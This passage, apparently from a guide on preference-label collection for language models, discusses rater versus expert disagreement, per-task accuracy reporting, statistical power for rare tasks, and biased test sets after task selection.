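Raters who agree may still be unable to judge the task, because the same confident mistake can fool them all. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two experts had each rated. Each group agreed internally on 2,885 of them, but the crowdworkers' verdict differed from the experts' on 9.2% of those. Both groups ranked the six language models in the same order, so a check on overall results would have missed the problem. A team should ask an expert to re-rate a sample from any task that ordinary raters may not understand. If the expert often disagrees with the raters, the team should hire experts for that task or give raters better tools, such as a way to run the code, before buying more labels.

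### Rare but serious tasks

The team should report accuracy and label counts for every task, because an average can hide a serious drop in accuracy on a rare task, such as questions about medicines.

Per-task results are noisy. If a task has 50 comparisons and the models differ in correctness on 15% of them, a standard test would miss a 10-point fall more than half the time. False alarms are also likely, because 20 separate tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one when nothing has changed.

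It is better to name the serious tasks in advance and test each on enough comparisons. If the models are equally accurate and pick different winners on a tenth of comparisons, ruling out a 3-point fall in accuracy on one task takes about 690 comparisons, using a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Raters would need to judge only the 69 or so on which the models disagree.

The team can also protect these tasks by guaranteeing each one the 450 labels it would get under uniform sampling. This requires at most 175 labels per task from the third batch. Giving a specialist task a large share of the labels need not lower average accuracy. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compared three mixes of counselling and general labels, and an equal mix, with 5,000 of each, had the best average accuracy across a counselling test and a general one.

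### A test set drawn from the selected tasks

Teams often hold out a random tenth of their collected labels as a test set. After task selection, such a test set over-represents the tasks that the rule favoured. In the example with relevance weights of 0.6 and 0.4, two of the 20 tasks supply 45% of the selection model's labels, so they would also supply about 45% of the test set. If accuracy rose by 4 points on those two tasks and fell by 1 point on the other 18, this test would show a gain of 1.25 points. A test with equal numbers from every task would show a loss of half a point.

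*RoboReward* (2026), which trains models to score videos of robots at work, compared a model trained on a narrow mix of data with one trained on the full mix, which also included many artificially created failures. On the part of the benchmark that matched the narrow mix, the two models had nearly the same average error, 0.80 and 0.81. On the whole benchmark, the narrow model's error was 1.45 and the full-mix model's was 0.85.

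The team avoids this by fixing the number of test comparisons for each task before the pilot, whatever the rule later chooses. It should also limit how often it uses the held-out tasks. If it tries ten useless rules and tests each at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to work. Testing each at the 0.5% level keeps the overall risk near 5%, but takes about 1.7 times as many comparisons. Or the team can compare the rules on some of the held-out tasks, then test only the best one, once, on the rest.
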